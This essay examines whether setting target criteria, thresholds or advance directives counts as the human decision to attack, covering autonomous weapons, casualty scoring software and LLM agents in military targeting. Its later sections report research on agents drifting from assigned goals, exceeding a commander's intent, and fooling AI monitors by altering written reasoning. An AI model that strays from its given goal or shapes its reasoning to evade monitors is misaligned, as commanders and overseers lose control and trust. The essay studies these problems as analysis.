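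Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily how the US military began setting limits on the civilian deaths a strike could risk. On the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, a drone crew had the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in view, with four people around him. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida replied that nobody could prove it and stopped the strike. Central Command later held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six and four people in view could go ahead without an argument. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For much of the Obama administration, it was zero for most targets, although Gersten said that someone like Osama bin Laden would have had a limit of 30.

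In practice, the limit determined who had to be asked, rather than forbidding anything outright. Gersten said he had woken General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and that Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported that the coalition fighting Islamic State changed who had to be asked by moving the power to accept a risk to civilians from the head of Central Command to the task force's commander or his deputy.

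The estimates that officers compared with the limit were often poor. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, told Defense Daily that planners had used old Iraqi census figures and that the Pentagon never checked its predictions against actual deaths. The Pentagon dropped the NCV from its doctrine in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful, but still trains analysts to estimate casualties. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026) includes a worksheet for doing so.

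Some people who want to protect civilians miss the NCV, the limit on expected civilian deaths in a strike. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, saw strong evidence that civilians fared better when the limit was low, because commanders got a clear message from the top. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that the number forced officers to discuss which deaths they would accept. Garlasco and Woods may both be right, because the NCV was a bad measurement but could still work as an instruction.

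### Narrow profiles and profiles of behaviour

Richard Moyes of Article 36 defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. A person who sets a profile chooses what to hit, and the data then determine where and when. Moyes contrasts this with firing an artillery shell, where the person chooses the place and time of impact. He had autonomous weapons in mind, but software that puts people on a list for an operator uses profiles in much the same way.

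A profile only approximates what the person who set it meant to target. People who lay anti-personnel mines mean to hit enemy soldiers, but a typical profile is "anything heavier than 10 kilograms", which includes children and goats. An anti-vehicle mine might require 150 kilograms, which excludes nearly everyone on foot but not a farmer's tractor. Moyes also imagines a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. A commander may want it to destroy armoured vehicles, but he has to know that any civilian cars on the same road also match the profile.

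Limits on area, time and the number of strikes can make up for a crude profile. The engine-seeking weapon may be acceptable for ten minutes over a column of tanks in the desert. If it searches a region for a week, it will encounter many more things its user didn't anticipate, and each extra strike is another chance to hit one of them.

Some profiles are narrow enough to need less help. The Israeli Harpy is a drone that circles over a chosen area looking for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of known enemy air-defence radars, dives onto one that matches, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Sari points out that the Harpy recognises its target by the feature that defines the category. An enemy air-defence radar is a military objective because of its function, and it emits the signal when performing that function.

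The person who loads that library can therefore foresee what kind of target the Harpy will hit, but not which radar or where. If the library is correct, the target will be an enemy air-defence radar that was transmitting in that area. She cannot foresee who will be next to it, so she still needs to know whether civilians live in the area.

The same is true of defences like the frigate's, since hardly anything but a missile comes in so low and fast. But a missile profile is narrow only if its criteria are, and the criteria that matched the Tornado were broad enough to include an aircraft.

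The SPICE-250 falls somewhere in between. It reportedly learns what a type of target looks like, and Sari notes that these learned features stand in for the legally relevant ones. That should work tolerably well for tanks, because most things that look like tanks are tanks. The person who sets the profile can at least imagine the exceptions, such as a wreck or a decoy, and test for them.

A person is a lawful target if he fights or belongs to an armed force, and human behaviour offers no sign of this comparable to the radar signal. Fighters may travel often, call many numbers and change address, but so do many other people, such as reporters, men who deliver gas bottles, doctors on their rounds and people with relatives in three towns. To foresee whom the profile will flag, the person setting it would have to list everyone who lives this way. She can't complete that list, and the war keeps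 adding to it. Families who flee the bombing change address and share phones, so a profile that worked reasonably well in peacetime may flag more and more civilians as the fighting goes on.

Moyes warns that when machine learning produces the profile, a human may see no resemblance between real targets and the things that wrongly match it. Even someone who knew the town well might not guess whom the system would pick.

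Moyes is wary of adding exceptions as a remedy, such as telling a weapon not to strike near an ambulance. The law presumes that people and things are civilian unless there is evidence that they are not, whereas a list of exceptions protects only what somebody remembered to include and the sensors can recognise. An ambulance with mud over its markings would lose its protection. He suggests that users should judge the risk to civilians as if the exceptions did not work. That seems wise, though it isn't a reason to leave the exceptions out.

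The person who sets a behavioural profile can sometimes predict how many civilians it will put on the list. From good tests, she might expect about 980 for the invented town, as long as the people in the tests resembled the people in the town. That is enough to show her that setting B is worse for civilians than setting A. But she doesn't know who the 980 are or what they have in common. If she did, she could have rewritten the profile to leave them out.

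## Can that early decision count as the human decision to attack?

Someone who sets a threshold, or loads a library of enemy radar signals into a weapon, makes a decision that may lead to people's deaths. Whether she has decided to attack those people is less clear. The best arguments that her decision counts as a decision to attack come from writers on autonomous weapons, where the early decision is the last one anybody makes because no approval stage follows. These arguments apply less well to the case of the man scored at 87.

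### Deciding in advance

A soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14, and launches a weapon that will find and attack them without further help. Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that the weapon extends the soldier's will, as a grenade does. In Wood's view, the weapon hits each vehicle because the soldier willed it, even though he never saw the vehicle and could not have recalled the weapon.

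The user can make the weapon's attacks match his intentions more closely by limiting it. Wood imagines a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations, and therefore can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. Its user can keep it away from building sites, send it over farmland only at night, give it a short range, and set it to switch off after an hour and to fire only when all its sensors indicate a tank. If it still kills someone on a bulldozer, the user knowingly took that risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is shooting.

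Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood locates human control in the policy loop, but requires the user to know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and would exclude weapons that go on learning in the field. If a stricter standard required people to control every individual attack directly, armies would have to give up many of their defences against missiles. They might also have to give up munitions that split into several warheads, because nobody who fires one can foresee exactly what each warhead will meet.

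Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking when people lose their last chance to affect what happens. A sniper loses it on pulling the trigger. With a cruise missile that can be reprogrammed in flight, people lose it when reprogramming is no longer feasible. With a drone that hunts for tanks on its own, they lose it at launch. Roorda calls the decision to go past this point the "central decision". Whoever makes it must know the situation, how the weapon works, what might change before it strikes, how good the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If they aren't convinced that the effects will be lawful, they have to plan further or call off the attack, and they bear the responsibility if they go ahead.

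On this view, the weapon need not be able to tell soldiers from civilians, because the law requires only that attacks comply with its rules, and people can ensure this by choosing where and when to use the weapon. The Dutch government has defended much the same position. It holds that commanders exercise meaningful control in a "wider loop" when they plan an attack, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*.

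People cannot deliberate faster just because the battle has sped up, so *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that they deliberate beforehand and record the result in an "advance control directive". Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients say which treatments, such as tube feeding, they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. Doctors who follow it are carrying out the patient's decision, even if the patient is unconscious by then.

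To write such a directive, a commander would work through simulations with lawyers and technical experts. The simulations would slow down fast systems, such as cyber defences, and speed up slow ones, such as long undersea patrols, so that a person could follow them. The directive would set out the missions and conditions it covers, the commander's aims and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each of the system's functions. The commander is then responsible for what the system does, provided that he was free to decide, knew the relevant facts and was capable of the task. If somebody with an agenda gave him only some of the facts, the decision was not really his, just as misleading information can invalidate a patient's directive. Devitt points out that people often feel responsible over long periods, as when someone who plants a garden feels responsible for the harvest six months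 later.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical version has worked badly. Patients' conditions change in ways that nobody discussed with them, and considerable evidence suggests that the directives make little difference to the outcomes that matter. Devitt replies that people can limit what a machine does, and that it will not reconsider the agreement. But the main problem in hospitals was that the situation changed, and a machine that sticks to an outdated directive makes that problem worse.

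The analogy also fails for a more basic reason. A patient's directive binds her doctors because it concerns her own body, and this does not justify accepting a commander's directive to take other people's lives. The comparison does show that a person's decision can still be their own months later.

### Judging an attack before it happens

During international talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025, Human Rights Watch argued that people should exercise control at the time of an attack, "not long before". The group does not demand absolute control, but it argues that limits become less effective the further ahead people set them. It gives proportionality as an example, because the expected harm to civilians and the military advantage can both change within minutes.

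Say a commander launches a Harpy, a drone that hunts radars, at six in the morning to clear the way for an air raid at eight. At seven, headquarters cancels the raid. At eleven, the drone finds an enemy radar that has moved next to a hospital since the launch, and dives onto it. An attack that looked proportionate at six now brings almost no military advantage and may kill patients.

Amoroso and Tamburrini have this kind of case in mind when they call the Dutch position overly permissive. The newer version of the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, and in that time enemies can move their radars close to schools or hospitals. The state has a duty of care towards civilians throughout, but its people can do nothing to fulfil it after the launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that people can exercise some of the human judgement about known, mapped targets during planning, but they think planning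 helps very little with targets that turn up during an operation. They also quote the International Committee of the Red Cross, which said in 2019 that the "wider loop" does not adequately capture the control that humanitarian law requires.

Roorda could answer that the commander in the example planned badly, and that she should have considered what might change and set the drone to stop searching at eight. That is a good answer. Both sides accept some delay between decision and effect, since even a bullet takes time to arrive, so the disagreement narrows to how well people can forecast what will happen in between.

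Susanne Burri, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, thinks a conscientious commander can solve the problem by using such weapons only where she can tell beforehand that the killing would be permissible. Under Johannes Himmelreich's test, she controls an outcome if giving the order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without the order. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander then has to know that the real battlefield resembles the one she has in mind. She can often know this at sea, but often not in a city where soldiers, civilians and machines keep reacting to one another. If things go wrong there, she may be able to say truthfully that she could not have known.

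Roorda points out that, paradoxically, the more sophisticated a weapon is, the less its commander may understand how it will respond, and the more tightly she may want to restrict it.

Human Rights Watch also doubts armies will respect their own limits. Supporters of cluster munitions said armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but states then repeatedly used them in cities and towns. Wood assumes armies act in good faith, and so has no reply to this. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to be wary of such weapons, but it doesn't settle whether a limit that an army does respect can count as a human decision.

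Armies can also judge proportionality in advance for people on a list, as Israeli commanders reportedly did by accepting a set number of civilian deaths for each junior militant. The philosopher Miller (2025) writes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* that Israel's forces seem to have applied proportionality in Gaza in an extremely permissive and crudely quantitative way. A much lower fixed number would be less cruel, but it would still be a crude measure because the military advantage of killing a militant depends on what he is doing at the time of the attack.

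### From the rule to the man

However carefully a legislature drafts a law against theft, somebody still has to establish that a particular person stole a particular bicycle. Similarly, a commander who decides that her forces may attack enemy fighters has not judged whether the man scored at 87 is one.

Speed cameras seem to manage without that second judgement. Speeding consists in driving above a certain speed, so an accurate measurement settles the matter, and a driver who thinks the camera was wrong can contest the fine. The Harpy resembles the camera in this respect: if its library is correct, a matching signal leaves little to judge about what the object is. (The radar's crew can't appeal, of course.)

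For a person whom software has scored, the reasoning has to go like this:

1. Our forces may attack enemy fighters.
2. Anyone who scores above 85 is an enemy fighter.
3. This man scores 87.
4. So our forces may attack him.

The commander can judge the first premise, and the software supplies the third. The second is false, as the system's error rate shows. At best, the commander can believe that most people who score above 85 are fighters. So the man may well be one, and in deciding to go ahead, she is deciding what proportion of mistakes to accept.

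Wood could reply that the soldier with the grenade also accepts some chance that civilians are in the building. But a civilian in the building dies as a side effect of an attack on the people shooting from it, and the attacker must legally weigh such deaths against what he expects the attack to achieve. The man scored at 87 is the person the army attacks, even if he turns out to deliver gas bottles. The question is then whether he was a lawful target at all, and soldiers must treat him as a civilian when in doubt. An army can't offset a mistake about him by pointing to the real fighters on the list. The bulldozer driver is in much the same position, so Wood's comparison with the grenade is weaker than it looks even for weapons that search for tanks.

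Roorda's own description of NATO's practice allows for this second judgement. NATO distinguishes specific targets, such as vehicle X at location Y, from targets that belong to an approved set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. When a member of an approved set turns up during an operation, staff still have to collect more data about it before they can put it forward for attack.

Miller similarly separates choosing Osama bin Laden as a target before a mission from recognising, during the mission, that the man in view is bin Laden. In this example, the earlier decision was about a particular person, and only the identification remained. Setting a threshold doesn't select a particular person, so whether a given man is a fighter and whether to attack him both remain to be decided.

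### Does the system respond to the right reasons?

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which Wood quotes and disputes. The first, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. These reasons include plain facts, such as the fact that an object is a tank. The second, "tracing", requires that we can trace what the system does to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

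Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the first condition. Wood objects that we control many things that cannot track our reasons. For example, a man might set his office thermostat, forgetting that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and may fall ill in the cold. The thermostat does not respond to the colleague's needs, but the man controlled it all along and is at fault.

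Wood seems right about technical control, but self-determination requires more, because it depends partly on whether different reasons would have led to a different decision. The man with the thermostat could have remembered his colleague, whereas someone who sets a threshold cannot take into account a particular person she has never heard of.

A frigate's missile defences can meet both conditions. The reason to fire is that something is about to hit the ship. The system responds to speed, height and direction, which usually indicate such a threat, so an object that turns away and is no longer a threat should also stop matching the system's criteria. The commander considers reasons the sensors can't register, for example by leaving the system off during a maritime festival. Tracing is easy too, because he knows what the system does and what a mistake would mean, and he switched it on that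 day. A system can still fail to meet the conditions if its criteria are poorly chosen, as happened when the Patriot's software mistook the Tornado for a missile.

The reason to attack the man would be that he fights, but the scoring system bases his score on his calls and movements. If he leaves his armed group but keeps phoning his brothers who are still in it, his score stays high even though the reason to attack him is gone. The data may also omit reasons not to attack, such as that he wants to surrender or that a patrol could arrest him.

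Miller expects this problem to last. Computers can follow only non-moral stand-ins for moral requirements, such as an instruction to shoot only at armed figures in light-blue uniforms with nobody nearby. Miller doubts that anyone will find stand-ins that reliably correlate with what matters morally. This is a minor worry for incoming missiles, because identifying them is mostly a physical question.

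The scoring software therefore fails the first condition by itself. The software and the people together can meet it if the operator has her own evidence, because they would then respond to facts about the man. If she only presses the button, no part of the arrangement responds to those facts.

Tracing is harder to assess because the developer may understand the features and a local analyst the town, without either understanding both. But if the commander knew that one name in ten was wrong and accepted it, as Abraham's sources say the officers' superiors in Gaza did, we could trace the resulting deaths to someone who understood, at least in outline, what he was doing. That would help a court, but it would not mean that anyone had judged the case of the man who delivers gas bottles.

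### Whose decision is it?

An early decision preserves the self-determination of whoever makes it, usually a commander or a developer, but not that of an operator who presses the button at the end.

Wood argues that people who simply defer to a decision-support system have stopped acting as moral beings and become "meat-robots pressing buttons". In Wood's view, such systems tend to be "will-offloading", whereas a well-limited autonomous weapon is "will-extending", though Wood accepts that good design and training can make a difference. This distinction implies that a weapon nobody can stop may express a human decision better than a system in which a person approves every target.

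One objection is that officers who set up a decision-support system also choose its parameters in advance, so they should be able to extend their wills through it too. Wood replies that the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, knowing that she will not control the weapon afterwards, whereas with decision support people become involved only after the system has produced its answer. This describes the operator well enough, but the objection concerns the officers who set the parameters, who act before the system produces anything.

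Wood's reply does make a better argument, that what someone decides when she sets a parameter depends partly on what she expects to happen next. The soldier who launches a weapon at D-14 knows that it will attack whatever matches. An officer may choose a loose threshold because she expects operators to check every name, in which case she has decided whom to investigate. If the operators then approve the names because they trust her threshold, the army attacks people whom nobody at either stage decided to attack.

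Roorda's account gives the early decision even less weight here. Setting the threshold can't be the central decision while somebody can still reject the target, because people can still affect what happens. The central decision falls to the last person who can stop the attack, who may be the operator or the crew that carries out the strike. That person is supposed to know the situation, the weapon and the quality of the intelligence. The operator with the 87 knows little of this, and the crew may know less about why the man is on the list.

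Roorda also assumed that people would do the planning. In 2015 Roorda found the idea of machines taking over the entire targeting process, from formulating goals to deciding when to launch, disturbing but "very unrealistic". Scoring software has not done that, but it has taken over much of the work of finding particular targets. Roorda's argument relies on staff to do that work and verify the intelligence behind it.

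Developers are further still from the attack. One may have chosen the features before the war began, for a customer whose plans she didn't know. Devitt's directives would separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. The commander who signs would need to know the system intimately, and more senior commanders would have to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility. If armies followed this proposal, they could not attribute a decision to kill to an engineer who never meant to make one.

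An army that believes its commanders make the decision to attack when they choose the criteria could say so openly. It could tell operators that they are carrying out an order, remove the approve button, and record each death under the commander's name. This would be fairer to the operators, who would no longer take the blame for somebody else's decision. It would also make commanders think harder about the threshold. It would help the people on the list less, because they would still need someone to consider whether they belong there.

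### Can people share the judgement?

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for one decision by one person. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, by Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, examines human agency across a system's lifecycle. AutoPractices, a project funded by the European Research Council, has published a toolkit of best practices for strengthening that agency. The toolkit addresses several levels of military command as well as the people who design, develop and analyse the systems.

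People can also lose agency at any of these stages. According to a map of practices published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025), the way people currently design military AI, train personnel and use the systems may reduce human agency in decisions to use force.

At a UN meeting in June 2026, Bode (2026) argued that we can't consider the use of a system in isolation from what came before. Armed forces should keep records that pass knowledge, concerns and information about risks across the chain of command, and should make sure feedback travels between the stages. With such records, whoever approved the target in Minab might have learned that an analyst had reportedly already identified the building as a school. Used this way, the lifecycle approach informs the judgement of the last person in the chain but doesn't replace it.

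Miller gives a more exact account of how several people can make one decision. A soldier sees a man digging and suspects that he is planting a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, an analyst concludes that he is planting one, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. The operator would not fire without the analyst's finding, and the analyst would not report it without expecting the operator to act on it. They share the aim that the man should die if and only if they know he is planting a bomb. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the killing.

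The operator in this story does not have to study the film herself, so Miller's account supports those who say she may rely on a colleague. But when Miller imagines robots in both roles, he finds that the shared aim disappears. Each robot performs its own task, and the one that identifies the target would do so whether or not the other fired. If software replaces only the analyst, nobody in the analyst's role cares whether the man is really planting a bomb. For weapons that need human approval, Miller therefore wants a human analyst to verify each target the system proposes, for instance with close-up images.

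The developer can't supply what is missing. She may share the general aim that the system's users kill only fighters, but she can't have an aim about a man she has never heard of.

Miller allows a single judgement to cover many targets. If many enemy aircraft attack at once and only an automatic defence can cope, nobody needs to make a separate judgement about each one. But someone must be able to override the system when the firing begins and throughout the engagement. Miller considers the situation a dilemma even when there are no civilians in the area, because the aircraft may turn out to belong to an ally. Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override, which would include the one Wood sends to D-14.

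Responsibility is easier to share than judgement. Miller points out that institutions can create new moral responsibilities by the way they design jobs, so an army could make twenty people answerable for a strike. But making more people answerable does not help the man being targeted if none of them has considered whether he is a fighter.

### When each side is right

Setting the criteria can amount to deciding to attack if four conditions hold:

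- The criteria pick out targets by what makes them targets, or by something that very rarely occurs without it.
- The area is small enough and the time short enough for the person to foresee what the system will encounter, including which civilians may be nearby.
- She understands the system, is free to refuse, and knows that it will attack whatever matches unless somebody intervenes.
- The system applies the criteria as she set them, which is less certain when it has to interpret instructions in ordinary language.

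A frigate's missile defences can meet all four conditions on the open sea. A Harpy that searches an uninhabited stretch of coast for half an hour comes close to meeting them. Whether the weapon in D-14 meets them depends on how likely it is that someone will be out operating a bulldozer.

When one of these conditions is not met, the critics are right that somebody has to judge again later. A long search over a town does not meet the second condition, so Human Rights Watch's objection applies even if the weapon recognises radars perfectly. A threshold does not meet the third if the officer who chose it assumed that operators would check the names.

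Behavioural profiles of people don't meet the first condition, and meeting the other three carefully can't make up for it. A commander may know the system's error rate exactly, limit the search to one district for one day, and accept full responsibility in writing, but she still won't know whether the man scored at 87 is a fighter.

An early decision can count as the human decision to attack a man if it is about him in particular. Suppose an analyst investigates him in March and concludes, for reasons she can give, that he is a fighter whom the army should attack. She has judged his case, and the operator who receives the file in April can rely on her judgement if the operator has good grounds to trust her and checks that nothing important has changed. Choosing the threshold does not count, even if the army does it the day before the strike, because that choice is not about him in particular.

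## Does it still count when the system interprets its instructions?

Software applies a threshold of 85 or a library of radar signals the same way every time. But a person or system has to interpret an instruction in ordinary language before acting on it. In an LLM agent, a large language model does this. Given a goal in words, it plans steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, examines the results, and repeats these steps until it judges that the goal has been met.

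After the commander gives instructions, the machine makes many choices that people used to make at the data-input stage. Davidovic concludes that human judgement has no real effect in the parts of targeting where such agents work. Davidovic is largely right about the commander's early decision, but underestimates what a person with her own evidence can still do at the end.

### A hostage in a truck

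In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander thinks that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks the agent which one. The agent searches the sensor data and finds that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes, though nobody told it to look for that color. It then names the most likely truck and gives its reasoning. With older software, somebody would have had to program the goal in advance, such as an alert when a vehicle crosses a line.

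To get that far, the agent has to settle several things the commander never mentioned. It chooses which cameras to search, and may send a drone for a better view. If its sources conflict, it decides which to rely on. It may set itself sub-goals, such as finding out what the hostage was last wearing. It also decides whether the evidence is good enough to give an answer or whether to ask a person.

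The commander hears "truck 4". If the blue patch behind that answer was a tarpaulin, the footage from the three cameras matches only because they all filmed the same tarpaulin. She may learn from the agent's reasoning that the answer depends on a patch of colour, but she is less likely to learn about footage the agent never searched.

Davidovic traces the problem to four features that also make agents useful: initiative, interpretation, goal-directedness and changing memory.

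An agent with initiative can gather evidence without consulting a person each time. Conventional systems request human input at points that designers fixed beforehand, whereas an agent can change when it requests input. If shade from trees once made an enemy vehicle appear a different colour, the agent may accept lower confidence next time or send another sensor. Designers can write a rule about when to consult someone, but the language model may interpret that rule too.

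The agent can also interpret material that nobody has put into a standard format. Suppose a drone films four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted request for fuel suggests a different number. Older software might average the figures or discard one, but an agent may treat the mismatch itself as significant. But this makes it harder for people to see how the agent reached its conclusion, and the same inputs may lead to a different conclusion each time.

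An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector is goal-directed, so it breaks that goal into smaller ones, such as watching the sector and identifying threats, and reorders them when a new radar track appears. In Davidovic's view, the agent reconceives what the commander intended by doing this.

The agent's memory also affects how it interprets its instructions. It may have marked an area as low-threat six hours ago, but now raise the threat level because it remembers that a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush. The agent can therefore respond differently to two situations that look identical to the operator, and she can't tell whether it knew more than she did or made a mistake. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that when one officer relieves another, the agent may pass on its inferences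 together with its observations, without marking which are which. The evening shift could then mistake the agent's morning guess about truck 4 for a fact.

### Whose judgement explains the attack?

Davidovic proposes, as a minimum test, that human judgement must be among the first things we would mention if asked why this target was hit and not another. It isn't enough that a person was present or that the attack required her signature.

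If soldiers storm truck 4, the commander's wish to find the hostage explains why they stormed a truck, but it would explain storming truck 5 equally well. They stormed truck 4 in particular because of the blue patch, which the agent concluded was the hostage's clothing. Davidovic argues that data fusion and intelligence analysis usually settle which target to attack, so if agents do both, the attack fails the test.

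The Harpy passes more easily, because a person chose the signals that single out its targets.

But systems that contain no language model also fail the test. No human judgement explains why the man scored at 87 is on the list and his neighbour with 84 is not. Davidovic treats agents as a new kind of problem because, with older tools, people decide in advance what to flag. That is only partly true of software that learns its own patterns. The NSA's analysts chose which features of a phone to include, but an algorithm determined how much each one counted.

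Agents do make things worse in one respect. An army can, at least in principle, find out how often a scoring system has been wrong about people like this man. If an agent improvises a criterion for a single question, such as "blue cloth in a truck", nobody knows its error rate because there is no record of earlier uses.

### Testing, oversight and the final decision

One of three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercise judgement when they develop and test the agent. Davidovic agrees that humans need not decide every step, but thinks an outcome can be too far removed from anything they judged. Once an agent sets its own sub-goals and revises them based on the information in its memory, neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's can explain the result.

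Work on testing mostly supports this reply. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, such as that a system's objective stays fixed and that old test results still describe it. All eight are weaker for agents, though the researchers inferred this from how agents work and ran no experiments. They also conclude that better methods could support narrower claims, such as that an agent will stay within a defined mission or that software will block certain actions before they happen. Testers might then show that an agent cannot order a strike without authorisation, which would be valuable, but this would not show that the agent understood the order as the commander did.

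*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to go further by turning the commander's intent and the rules of engagement into clauses that software checks before a system acts. The software would apply rules that the commander approved earlier, although the proposal treats this as applying the commander's judgement to every engagement at machine speed. A clause that forbids attacks on schools would not have protected the school in Minab if the software drew on a database that listed it as a military building.

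Another objection is that people can supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this seriously because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who demand human judgement. But an agent makes so many choices so quickly that Davidovic can't imagine anyone following them without the help of a second AI system. The human would then be judging whether the agents were performing as expected instead of whether to attack the truck. The second system may also be easy to fool. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rate of AI judges by up to 90 percent. Armies have their own reason to resist close supervision. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, expects human delays to severely degrade the performance of fast AI-driven systems.

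A supervisor doesn't have to follow everything, though. She could watch the three clips behind "truck 4" in a minute or two and might recognise the tarpaulin. It would take her much longer to find out what the agent had overlooked.

Davidovic uses an example to answer the most natural objection, that a human still makes the final decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that the accused owns the right type of gun and that somebody like him was near the scene, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man in good faith. We would explain the mistake by what the officer left out, not by the prosecutor's decision to file the charge. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute similarly calls the line between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice, because often the only difference is a person prone to automation bias. The experiments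 with cadets and Israeli soldiers give some reason to doubt that people are always so compliant.

The police example is persuasive because the officer withheld something. It shows how much a prosecutor depends on whoever selects her evidence, but one who makes her own inquiries may find the alibi. Similarly, a commander can send a patrol to look into truck 4 before anyone opens fire. What the patrol saw would then be one of the main reasons for what happened next, and the attack would pass Davidovic's test even though an agent had suggested where to look.

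However, agents make independent evidence harder to get. The operator with the 87 could ask a drone crew what it had seen. If an agent directs the drone, it also chooses what the crew sees, using the same reasoning she wants to check. She would need evidence from an informant, a patrol or a sensor that the agent doesn't control.

Davidovic acknowledges that the argument implies that agents should be banned from these roles, but considers a ban unrealistic. The alternative is to stop treating a human who is only nominally in control as a safeguard, and to invest in better tests and in controls that don't depend on a language model's interpretation. Those measures could save many lives, but they would not make anyone consider whether to kill the man on the list.

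### Staff officers interpret orders too

Commanders have always relied on other people to work out what they meant. Under mission command, which NATO has adopted as its command philosophy, a commander states the purpose and the desired outcome and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian version of the principle, "what not how".

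Turning a broad aim into smaller tasks is ordinary staff work. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), which proposes automating this planning, describes how a brigade commander studies the intent of the division and corps commanders above. Software can extract that intent and the specified tasks from the written order. The commander then uses their own judgement to add tasks that nobody ordered but that seem necessary.

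So the fact that agents set sub-goals can't be a decisive objection to them. If a staff officer had searched the footage and named truck 4, the commander would have judged the evidence no more than she does with an agent, but the officer would have judged it. His judgment helps explain why truck 4 was chosen, and he can be the person who considered the case before anybody attacked. Replacing him with an agent removes that person from the chain.

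Other differences are matters of degree. Australian doctrine bases trust on competence at the assigned task, and a commander may have watched an officer work for years. An agent could build a record too, provided it didn't keep changing. Staff officers also check one another, often without meaning to. Richard and colleagues imagine a planning system that assigns supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to separate agents. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different timelines. Human planners would probably discover the mismatch when they talked to each other, but the software has replaced those conversations.

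*The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, uses the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" for an AI system that exceeds its commander's intent by doing something unanticipated. The phrase is misleading because insubordination means understanding an order and defying it, and the agent may simply have misread the order. Under mission command, an officer who does something unanticipated may even deserve praise. Richard and colleagues identify the real difficulty, which is that an agent changing its priorities because of new intelligence can look exactly the same from outside as one that has misunderstood the commander. An officer can also misunderstand, but the commander can ask him what he took the order to mean, and the officer knows that he will have to answer for the result.

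### Do agents keep to what the commander meant?

According to Richard and colleagues, testers have no agreed measure of this. *WARBENCH* (2026) reports that evaluations of military language models mostly score tactical success. An agent could score well on such a test by destroying far more than its commander wanted.

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) reports a small experiment in which four small language models received ten mission commands in plain language. Gemma, the smallest, succeeded at all ten, while Qwen failed every command that involved an unknown vehicle, several events at once or a policy restriction. Some models sent several agents to the east gate and left other gates uncovered, a mistake a human guard would probably avoid without being told. Ten commands are too few to rank the models, and all four are much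 weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the kind of failure matters more than the failure rates.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested stronger models, though on trading shares. They told each agent to maximise profit, then pressured it to favour companies with lower emissions. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal for 30 rounds. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had strayed, several strayed too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Newer models have since replaced these as well. If the weakness persists, an agent that inherits another system's records could also inherit its mistaken aim, even while the commander's original order remained unchanged on file.

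The wording of the instructions also mattered. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently when the researchers told it to use its whole budget, including the shares it already held, but did not fully do so when they left this out. Commanders leave much unsaid because they expect subordinates to know it.

### What armies use and what they have announced

The Pentagon had more than 100,000 Maven users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That month it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), so some of that work evidently ran on them. Maven ran Claude during the Iran war, but this does not establish that Claude worked as an agent or interpreted anyone's orders.

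The clearest reports of agents and similar tools in use concern other jobs. Technical experts built dozens of apps, including AI bots, alongside US Transportation Command staff during the Iran war, as Vincent reported in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026). The US Army's cyber command is expanding its use of agents on its networks and has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents, according to Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far armies have got with agents for data fusion. For example, there is no public evidence that an agent runs Lattice, the defence company Anduril's battle-management platform.

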